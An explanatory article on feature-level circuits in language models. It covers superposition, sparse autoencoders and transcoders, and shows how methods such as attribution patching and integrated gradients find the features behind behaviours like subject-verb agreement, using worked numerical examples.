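# Feature-level circuits in language models: what a learned feature depends on, what it affects, and what changes when it is removed

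## What are features, and what does it mean for one to belong to a circuit?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The intermediate results of this computation are vectors of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these activations represent and how earlier ones produce later ones. One method splits activations into features, which are directions that often match something a person can name, such as an apostrophe or a plural subject. It then maps which features influence which others, and this map is called a feature-level circuit. Researchers use these circuits to explain a model's behaviour, and some also hope to change it, for example by removing the features through which a classifier responds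 to a person's gender.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Much circuit research describes them using the framework set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns this sum into logits.

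Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a late layer can read what an early one wrote even if twenty others lie between them, and information stays in the stream unless some layer writes its negative. For the same reason, the stream's individual coordinates have no special role. One could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. The coordinates inside the MLP do have a special role, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. These are usually called the model's neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and some other papers also use the word for coordinates on which no such function acts, such as those of the MLP's output, so a comparison between features and neurons depends on which coordinates are counted as neurons.

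### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Few neurons in an MLP stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one MLP neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

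The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks, including one trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

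Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours. The network can tolerate or filter out these false readings as long as few features are active at once. In such a network, a neuron responds to several features because its axis lies near several feature directions. These results come from tiny networks with synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far the results generalise.

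Superposition is probably not the only reason a single neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues considered one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

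### Sparse autoencoders

If the useful directions do not coincide with neurons, something has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of a model's activations. It splits an activation vector **x** as follows:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

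Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, a vector of length 1, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength on this token. Most features have a strength of zero on most tokens. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input, and the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

Take an activation with three coordinates, **x** = (1.4, 2.3, 0.8), and suppose that only two features are active. Feature A has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 2. Feature B has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. The bias is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Then

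- feature A contributes (1.2, 1.6, 0),
- feature B contributes (0, 0.6, 0.8),
- and with the bias the reconstruction comes to (1.3, 2.3, 0.9).

The remainder, (0.1, 0, −0.1), is the error. A real dictionary is far larger. Bricken and colleagues mostly examined one with 4,096 features for an MLP of 512 neurons, and collected 8 billion activation vectors to train it.

Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i |f_i|$, that grows with the total strength of the active features. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, varied α and found a smooth trade-off with no natural stopping point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. Reconstruction error can also worsen the model's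 predictions. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

A learned feature depends on both the model and the dictionary. One concept may be spread over several features. A specialised feature can also represent part of what a broader feature would otherwise represent. For example, a "Paris" feature could represent the property of being a city while the general "city" feature stays at zero. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, caution against concluding that information is missing because a feature is inactive.

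### Ablation, patching and steering

The formula also shows how to change one feature without changing the others. To change feature A's strength, a researcher multiplies A's direction by the new strength minus the old one, adds the result to the activation, and runs the rest of the model. Three kinds of intervention differ only in how the researcher chooses the new strength.

| Intervention | Source of the new strength | Strength of A | Resulting activation |
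|---|---|---|---|
| None | the model's own run | 2 | (1.4, 2.3, 0.8) |
| Ablation | zero, or the feature's average | 0 | (0.2, 0.7, 0.8) |
| Patching | a run on a different input | 0.5 | (0.5, 1.1, 0.8) |
| Steering | the researcher's choice | 5 | (3.2, 4.7, 0.8) |

Ablation tests what the model loses without a feature, while patching tests whether the feature carries information that distinguishes two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues patched features in sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. They ran the model on a variant with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the feature strengths, and copied some of them into the run on the original sentence to see how far the prediction moved towards the variant's. The change in an output measure caused by patching a feature is that feature's indirect effect.

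Researchers usually steer a model to control its behavior. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) holds a feature at a fixed value throughout generation, while *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) adds a multiple of the largest feature strength found on the prompt.

All the activations in the table keep the error (0.1, 0, −0.1). Some experiments instead replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which would give (0.1, 0.7, 0.9) for the ablation above. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the measured effect then comes from removing both the feature and the error. Keeping the error avoids that problem, though the edited activation may still be one that no ordinary text would produce.

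### The reading side and the writing side

The direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ belongs to the SAE's decoder, the half that rebuilds the activation. The strengths come from the other half, the encoder:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $c_i$ is a constant, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the direction along which the encoder measures the activation for feature $i$. The direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ need not equal $\mathbf{d}_i$. In the example, measuring **x** − **b** along A's own direction gives 2.54 instead of 2, mainly because the directions of A and B overlap. The encoder can correct for this by tilting the direction it uses for A away from B's direction or by adjusting the constant.

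Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active. When it is, the feature adds its decoder vector to the stream. (Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector for both in their main dictionaries, so their features read and write along one direction.) The usual way to label a feature is to collect the texts on which it is strongest and summarise what they share. Such a label describes what activates the feature, but the effect of removing it depends on the decoder vector and on how later layers use it.

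Two features that Arad and colleagues steered in Google's Gemma-2 models show that what activates a feature can be very different from what it does to the output. A layer-8 feature activates most strongly on forms of "primary", and its decoder direction also points towards "primary" in the vocabulary, so it would naturally be labelled a "primary" feature. Yet amplifying it barely raises the probability of that word. At high strength, the model instead outputs "school" repeatedly, as if the preceding word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature has a decoder direction that points towards "hair", and when it is amplified to a moderate strength, the model writes fluent sentences about a girl's hair, even though none of the feature's strongest activating tokens are among the words it promotes.

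Arad and colleagues randomly sampled 100 features per layer and found the first pattern mostly in the first half of the model and the second mostly in the last third. Liu and Deng found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B using only the model's weights. Features in the middle layers scored low on both counts, meaning that they neither match the tokens that activate them nor push clearly towards particular output tokens. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles. If so, describing them requires identifying which other features activate them and which features they activate.

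### From curve detectors to a closing parenthesis

Describing features by their connections began in research on image models. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. Upstream means in an earlier layer, and downstream means in a later one. In the image model InceptionV1, they found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle. Such a neuron has positive weights from simpler detectors for the same angle, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite angle. When Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand, they got a detector that behaved much like the original.

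Another of their circuits shows the difficulty described above. One neuron detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, and it is a reason to build circuits from directions instead of neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues traced the causes of a feature's activity in Pythia-70M. The feature is in the last layer and is active inside parentheses, and its direction, passed through the unembedding matrix, favours variants of the closing parenthesis. They took 20 contexts in which the feature reached at least half its maximum strength, ablated the previous layer's features one at a time, and ranked them by how far the target's strength fell. They then repeated this for the most influential features, working back layer by layer to build a small tree of causes.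 Each edge in the tree is a measured effect, whereas Olah and colleagues used weights as edges. Many features in the tree resemble their neighbours in adjacent layers and point in similar directions, as one would expect because the residual stream carries information forward unchanged. Some edges may therefore show a signal persisting more than a new step of computation.

The graphs have since become much larger. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a dictionary of 30 million features. The features came from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate what an MLP computes.

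The parenthesis tree runs backwards from one chosen feature, so it records which upstream features activate that feature but not what else they do. Someone planning to remove an upstream feature would want to know those other effects. Even a feature that is easy to interpret can have many small effects. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes, the logit of a following "s" fell the most, as they expected, but some 12,000 other logits also fell, and they plotted only the drops above 0.1. A feature's effects can also vary from text to text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and rarely found that removing a feature changed the logits consistently. The effects varied most for features involved in copying or rule-following,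 presumably because the thing to copy differs from prompt to prompt.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard for circuits, under which anyone who understands one should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Applying that standard to a learned feature in a language model means asking what computation the feature supports and what else changes if someone removes it.

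## How are the features behind a behaviour found, and the links between them measured?

Ablating features one at a time, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their parenthesis tree, works when there is one target feature and the candidates all sit in the layer before it. A behaviour such as choosing between "is" and "are" can involve features in every layer, and the dictionaries for even a small model contain hundreds of thousands of them. Marks and colleagues made the search affordable by estimating most of the effects from gradients. Their method dates from 2024, and several later studies of larger models adapt it. It has five steps:

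1. Rewrite the model's activations as sums of features and errors, without changing their values.
2. Choose a number, computed from the model's output, that measures the behaviour.
3. Estimate how much each feature and each error affects that number.
4. Keep those whose effect exceeds a threshold.
5. Estimate how much of the effect passes directly from one remaining node to another, and keep the links that exceed a second threshold.

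### Features and errors inside the computation

An SAE normally sits outside the model and doesn't affect its computation. Marks and colleagues insert SAEs into the model by replacing the activation **x**, at each point where they have an SAE, with its decomposition into features, bias and error. The model's output stays the same, but the strength of each feature becomes an intermediate result of the computation, so a researcher can take the derivative of the output with respect to that strength.

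The dictionaries trained for Pythia-70M cover the embeddings and, in each of the six layers, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. These 19 dictionaries have 32,768 features each, or about 620,000 in total at every token position, but typically only tens to a couple of hundred per dictionary are active on a given token.

These dictionaries capture between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, and the part they miss is called the error. Without it, the circuit would describe a damaged model, so the error at each place and position becomes its own node, called an error node. Error nodes are much cruder than features, since an error is a whole vector that may carry many unrelated things, and nobody can label it by looking at the texts that activate it. An error node with a large effect marks a place where the dictionary has missed something the behaviour needs.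 In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues noted that better dictionaries left less of the total effect on error nodes, and suggested using this to test dictionary quality.

The method treats the error as a constant when it differentiates with respect to features. The error is **x** minus the reconstruction, and the program adds the two back together. If the error were allowed to vary, a change in a feature's strength would cause equal and opposite changes in the reconstruction and the error, so the derivative with respect to every feature would be zero. A second adjustment passes the gradient back to the original activation, so that upstream nodes still receive it.

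### Estimating the effect of one node

The output measure, *m*, depends on the behaviour. For verb agreement it can be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The method also needs a pair of prompts that differ only in the relevant respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt). The indirect effect of a node *a* is then

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

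Here "do" means setting *a* to its value from the patch prompt. A positive result means that this one node's plural value moves the model towards "are". When there is no natural pair of prompts, as with ordinary text, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead.

Computing this exactly takes one extra run of the model per node. Nodes with the same value on both prompts can be skipped, since patching them changes nothing, but many remain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example whose strengths differed between the two prompts, using Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries for the residual stream alone.

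Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a straight-line estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The first factor is the slope of the measure with respect to the node on the clean prompt, and the second is the change in the node. Two forward runs give the values, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all nodes at once. A feature's slope is the dot product of its direction and the gradient of *m* with respect to the activation. Suppose the gradient in the earlier three-coordinate example is (1, 0.5, −1). Feature A has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so its slope is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If patching lowers its strength from 2 to 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.5.

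The estimate fails when the slope on the clean prompt is very different from the average slope between the feature's clean and patch strengths. For example, suppose a feature has no effect on the metric *m* until its strength *a* passes 1, so that *m* = 3 ReLU(*a* − 1). If its strength is 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the patch prompt, the exact indirect effect is 3. But the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect and the feature is left out of the circuit.

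Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was mostly accurate, but it underestimated effects for the first layer's MLP and for the residual stream in early layers. This is probably because an early feature affects the output through many nonlinear steps, any of which may be flat at the clean value.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope at several points between the two values and takes the average:

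$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

They used *N* = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the example, the ten points are 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.2. The slope is 3 at the five points above 1 and zero at the other five, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 3, the exact answer. (With other numbers the result would be close but not exact.)

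This version significantly improved the estimates for the early layers, and the reported circuits use it. It needs more computation because it cannot process two nodes in parallel if one is downstream of the other, so the extra computation grows with both *N* and the depth of the model.

The last step is to average each node's estimated effect over the dataset and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The circuit therefore also includes nodes that push the model towards the wrong answer.

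### Scoring a link between two nodes

A list of important features does not show which of them activates which. For an edge from an upstream node *u* to a downstream node *d*, the quantity of interest is how much the output measure changes if *u* takes its patch value but only *d* responds to it directly. Other nodes may lie between the two, and the part of the influence that runs through them belongs to other edges. Marks and colleagues estimate the edge's effect as

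$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(m; u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_{u,\,\mathrm{stop}(W)}\, d \;\, (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

where *W* is the set of nodes between *u* and *d*, and "stop" means that the calculation holds them constant. Reading from right to left, the formula multiplies the change in *u* by the direct slope of *d* with respect to *u*, and then by the slope of the measure with respect to *d*. All slopes are those on the clean prompt.

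The 2024 version reached the direct slope by subtraction. For an edge from one layer's residual stream to the next, Marks and colleagues computed the full slope of *d* with respect to *u* and took away the part that passes through each intermediate node *w*:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(m; u \to d) = \nabla_d m \left(\nabla_u d - \sum_{w} \nabla_w d \,\nabla_u w\right)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

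The two versions agree as long as no intermediate node feeds another. This holds within a layer of Pythia, where the attention and MLP parts run in parallel. In a model whose MLP reads the output of the same layer's attention part, the sum would subtract the path through both of them twice. Holding the intermediate nodes constant avoids the double subtraction.

Here is a small example. A "plural subject" feature is 2.0 stronger on the patch prompt than on the clean one. It feeds two other features:

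- a "plural verb" feature, which rises by 0.5 for each unit of the subject feature and raises the output measure by 1.2 for each unit of its own strength,
- and a "clause boundary" feature, for which the two slopes are 0.3 and 0.8.

The edge to the verb feature has an effect of 2.0 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the edge to the boundary feature has an effect of 2.0 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the subject feature reaches the output by no other path, its effect as a node is the sum, 1.68.

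Adding a link from the boundary feature to the verb feature with a slope of 0.4 raises the full slope of the verb feature with respect to the subject feature to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. Using this slope would give the direct edge an effect of 1.488. Subtracting the path through the boundary feature returns the slope to 0.5 and the effect to 1.2. The new path is counted instead on the edge from the subject feature to the boundary feature, whose effect rises from 0.48 to 0.768 because the boundary feature now affects the output in two ways. The subject feature's total effect is then 1.2 + 0.768 = 1.968. Without the subtraction, the two edges would add up to 2.256, counting the new path twice.

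Node effects do not add up in this way, so a circuit's node scores rank the nodes but are not shares of the behaviour. In the first version of the example, the three features have effects of 1.68, 1.2 and 0.48. These sum to 3.36, twice the real change, because the two later features pass on the same signal that the subject feature sends.

Every edge score also contains the slope of the chosen measure. If the subject feature strongly activated a third feature that has no bearing on "is" or "are", that edge would score zero and disappear from the graph. The circuit shows only how a feature contributes to one behaviour, so to learn what else the feature does, a researcher has to choose other measures and compute the scores again.

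### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of English sentence. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject of the missing verb is singular or plural.

| Sentence type | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
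| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

They found a circuit for each type on one set of pairs and evaluated it on another. To evaluate a circuit *C*, they ran the model with every node outside *C* held at its average value for that token position. The faithfulness of the circuit is

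$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m*(*C*) is the average of the measure in this run, *m*(*M*) is the average for the whole model, and *m*(∅) is the average when all nodes are ablated. If the measure is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6.

To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit, left the rest of the model intact, and applied the same formula, written *F*(*M* \ *C*). If the measure falls to 0.85 in the example, *F*(*M* \ *C*) is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for *F*(*M* \ *C*). A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave *F*(*M* \ *C*) high if the model has a spare mechanism for the same task.

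In Pythia-70M, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, averaged over the four sentence types, while neuron circuits needed many more nodes. Completeness was also good, since ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. This is good evidence that the top-ranked features matter for agreement.

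The evidence that the features are sufficient on their own is weaker, because the small circuits include error nodes. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, and even large circuits could no longer reach full performance. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. The evaluation also skipped the first third of each circuit, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and were not expected to carry over to test sentences with different words. The scores therefore measure how the model uses information about grammatical number in its later layers more than how it first recognises a plural noun.

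To see how the features work together, they examined the circuit for agreement across a relative clause in detail. They had to label each feature by hand, so they set the threshold high enough to keep the circuit small, at 86 nodes. Of these, 69 are features and 17 are error nodes. The features fall into groups according to what activates them and what they promote:

- Most of the nodes, 48 features and 8 errors, detect whether the subject is singular or plural. The labels in the conference slides by Marks and colleagues range from single words, such as "mothers", to categories such as plural professions and animate plural nouns.
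- Another 5 features and 4 errors respond to the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, for example to relative pronouns such as "that".
- The remaining 16 features and 5 errors act at the end of the clause. Some respond to the end of a plural noun phrase, and many directly promote singular or plural verbs.

These groups form two pathways. In the first, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verb forms in general. The second starts with the same features, but features that detect clause boundaries then carry the number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to handle "the girls that the teacher sees" and "the girls near the teacher" largely the same way.

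This readable circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21. With everything outside it ablated, about a fifth of the model's performance remains, and part of that fifth passes through error nodes that nobody can label. This is low compared with the result that fewer than 100 nodes account for most of the performance, but that result is an average over four sentence types. Agreement across a clause probably needs more nodes than the simpler types do, if only because information must travel between several positions. The description of the two pathways may be correct, but it covers a small part of what the model does with these sentences, so anyone who edited the model based on it would be ignoring most of the mechanism.

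### What averaging hides

A circuit combines effects from many prompts and often from many positions within each prompt. In the agreement sentences, the third word always plays the same role, so Marks and colleagues treated the same feature at two positions as two nodes and averaged each node's effects over the examples. In ordinary text, such as the biographies they used to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender, the word at a given position does not play the same role in every prompt. They therefore added up each feature's effects over all positions in a prompt and then averaged over prompts, so each feature appears once in the circuit.

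Adding a feature's effects over positions hides where the feature acts, and positive effects at one position can cancel negative effects at another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports separate scores for each position in five models, though for edges between whole model components and not for SAE features. When the signed scores were added over positions, 7–13% of the total attribution cancelled out. The loss was limited because most of the attribution, 64–74%, was at the position where the model makes its prediction. It could be larger in longer texts with several relevant positions.

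*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem by marking spans of text that play the same role in every example, even when their lengths differ, and scoring each span separately. Its circuits, built from model components, balanced size and faithfulness better than earlier ones. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on the original method.

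Averaging over examples can also hide features that matter in only a few of them. If a feature has an effect of 0.5 in one sentence out of ten and none in the others, its average effect is 0.05. That is below the 0.1 threshold for the 86-node circuit, so the circuit would omit the feature, even though it might determine the answer in the sentences where it is active. Averaging can also combine separate mechanisms. If half the examples rely on one mechanism and half on another, the average includes both, and the graph suggests a single mechanism that no example uses.

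Li and Subramani measured how much the circuits for individual examples overlap, using Gemma-2-2B and six tasks with 1,000 examples each. For each example, they took the top 10% of scored features as the circuit. They then collected the features that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. On average, these features made up only 17.3% of an example's circuit. The figure was 41% for two-digit addition but only 2–5% for Boolean logic and two sets of science exam questions.

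In one of the tasks, the model reads a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and should continue with "Frodo". Ablating all 256 features that the examples shared left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example.

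The comparison is not quite even, because an example's own top 10% contains roughly one to three thousand features, and removing that many would probably do some general damage. This does not affect the first half of the result. A researcher who kept only the features common to most examples would have a circuit of 256 features that the model can work without.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping examples that may rely on similar mechanisms, then running an existing circuit-discovery method within each group. This revealed different mechanisms within what had looked like a single task.

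### Circuits for behaviours that nobody chose

Marks and colleagues had already combined grouping with circuits, but their aim was to find behaviours automatically instead of writing a dataset for each one. They took tokens from a large text collection, The Pile, that Pythia-70M predicted correctly and with high confidence, and left out those that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. They represented each case by a vector based on the model's internal state, such as its feature strengths or the gradient of its loss, and clustered the vectors. For each cluster they computed a circuit, setting nodes to zero because there were no paired prompts. This gave thousands of circuits with almost no human input. One cluster contains number sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3", and another contains places where the next word is "to" before a verb. The circuit for each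 contains more than one mechanism, although each cluster looks like a single behaviour. In the second circuit, some features respond to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and others respond to the object in phrases such as "asked us to". These examples are persuasive, but they were selected, and Marks and colleagues described how to evaluate the clusters and circuits as an open problem.

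### Larger models

Pythia-70M is a tiny model, and its dictionaries were made for the study. The 2025 version of the paper added Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 30 times as many parameters, using a public set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. About 500 nodes were enough to recover most of Gemma's performance on the agreement tasks. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 223 nodes, which again had a faithfulness of 0.21. It contains the same two pathways, plus a kind of feature that they did not find in Pythia. These features are active throughout a noun phrase whose main noun is plural, except on singular nouns inside it. Some features in the public dictionaries are active almost only on the marker that opens a text, and these can have large effects on the output even though nobody can interpret them.

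A harder task required changes to the method. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied it to Gemma-1 2B, an earlier model of similar size. Their prompts show a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model has to continue the pattern. They reported that the original approach "did not work out of the box" and made three main changes:

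- They grouped positions by the type of token, so that a feature has one node for all the arrows, another for all the answers, and so on.
- They measured the model's predictions for every example pair except the first. With only the last pair, features relevant to the task often received large negative scores on the other pairs, possibly because the model can do much of the work by copying.
- They ablated nodes to zero instead of to their average, on the grounds that zero is the usual value of a sparse feature.

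With these changes, circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out the earlier layers partly because they mostly process individual tokens and partly because the estimates of indirect effects were poor there. Integrated gradients had reduced this second problem in Pythia, but it returned in this deeper model. The circuits were also less concentrated, as disabling a task required removing several hundred features, compared with tens in the original experiments.

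The circuits pointed to two kinds of feature. One kind is active on the answers in the prompt and seems to detect which task they illustrate. The other is active mostly on the arrows, just before the model has to carry out the task. The graph contained links from the first kind to the second, which Kharlapenko and colleagues tested by ablating the detecting features while holding the attention patterns fixed. The corresponding executing features became much weaker for most tasks, but not for naming a person's profession or turning a verb into its "-ing" form. This test is more convincing than the gradient estimate alone because it measures how the downstream feature changes when the upstream one is removed.

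They also checked whether each circuit is specific to its task. For each task, they ablated the most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then measured performance on all the other tasks. Performance mostly dropped only on the task itself and on closely related ones, such as translation into another language. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove one ability without harming others, but the tasks were short and simple, and they measured side effects only on other tasks of the same format.

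Computing a feature circuit for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B now takes little compute. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the circuits for that model took about 10 of the project's 250 GPU-hours, using only single prompts and ablation to zero. The other 240 went into steering groups of features to find out what they influenced. Training the dictionaries takes more compute, since the method needs one for every place in the model that it covers. Li and Subramani studied five models but computed feature circuits only for Gemma-2-2B, mainly because the other four would have required training 108 new dictionaries.

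## How do transcoders trace the computation on one prompt?

Marks and colleagues score an edge by measuring slopes, and the slope between two SAE features can change from one prompt to the next because an MLP often lies between them. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features that feed it, and a later feature rises by 2 for each unit of the neuron's output. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, the neuron is off, and a slight increase in *a* does nothing to the later feature. If *a* stays at 0.5 but *b* = 1, the neuron is on, and the later feature rises by 2 for each unit of *a*. The first feature's influence therefore depends on the second. In a real MLP, the path from one SAE feature to another can run through thousands of such neurons.

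Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the problem. Patching it on one text may show that it activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate that later feature, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without activating it.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

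Their solution is to replace the MLP with something easier to read. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active features at a time:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **x** is the MLP's input. The formula is almost the same as for an SAE, but a transcoder learns to match the MLP's output instead of rebuilding **x**. Training minimises

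$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

A transcoder feature therefore reads along $\mathbf{e}_i$ before the MLP and writes along $\mathbf{d}_i$ after it, so it stands for a step of the computation and not just for something the model represents. Once every MLP has a transcoder in its place, the direct path from a feature *s* to a feature *t* in a later layer, at the same token, is the residual stream, which only adds. The contribution of *s* to *t* is then

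$$f_s \,(\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t)$$

The first factor is the strength of *s* on this prompt. The second is the virtual weight, a fixed number computed from the transcoders without running the model.

Suppose features A and B from the SAE example were transcoder features, with output directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a later feature T reads along (1, 1, −1). The virtual weight from A to T is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and from B to T it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. On a prompt where A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, the two edges are 2.8 and −0.2. If T's constant is −1, its strength is 2.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.6. On another prompt, A has strength 0.5 and B still has strength 1. A's edge is then only 0.7, and the sum is 0.7 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.5, so T stays off.

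In this example, the edges add up to T's input, but T still has a threshold, so whether A can activate T depends on T's other inputs. The transcoder moves the nonlinearity from between the features to inside them, where a researcher can see it.

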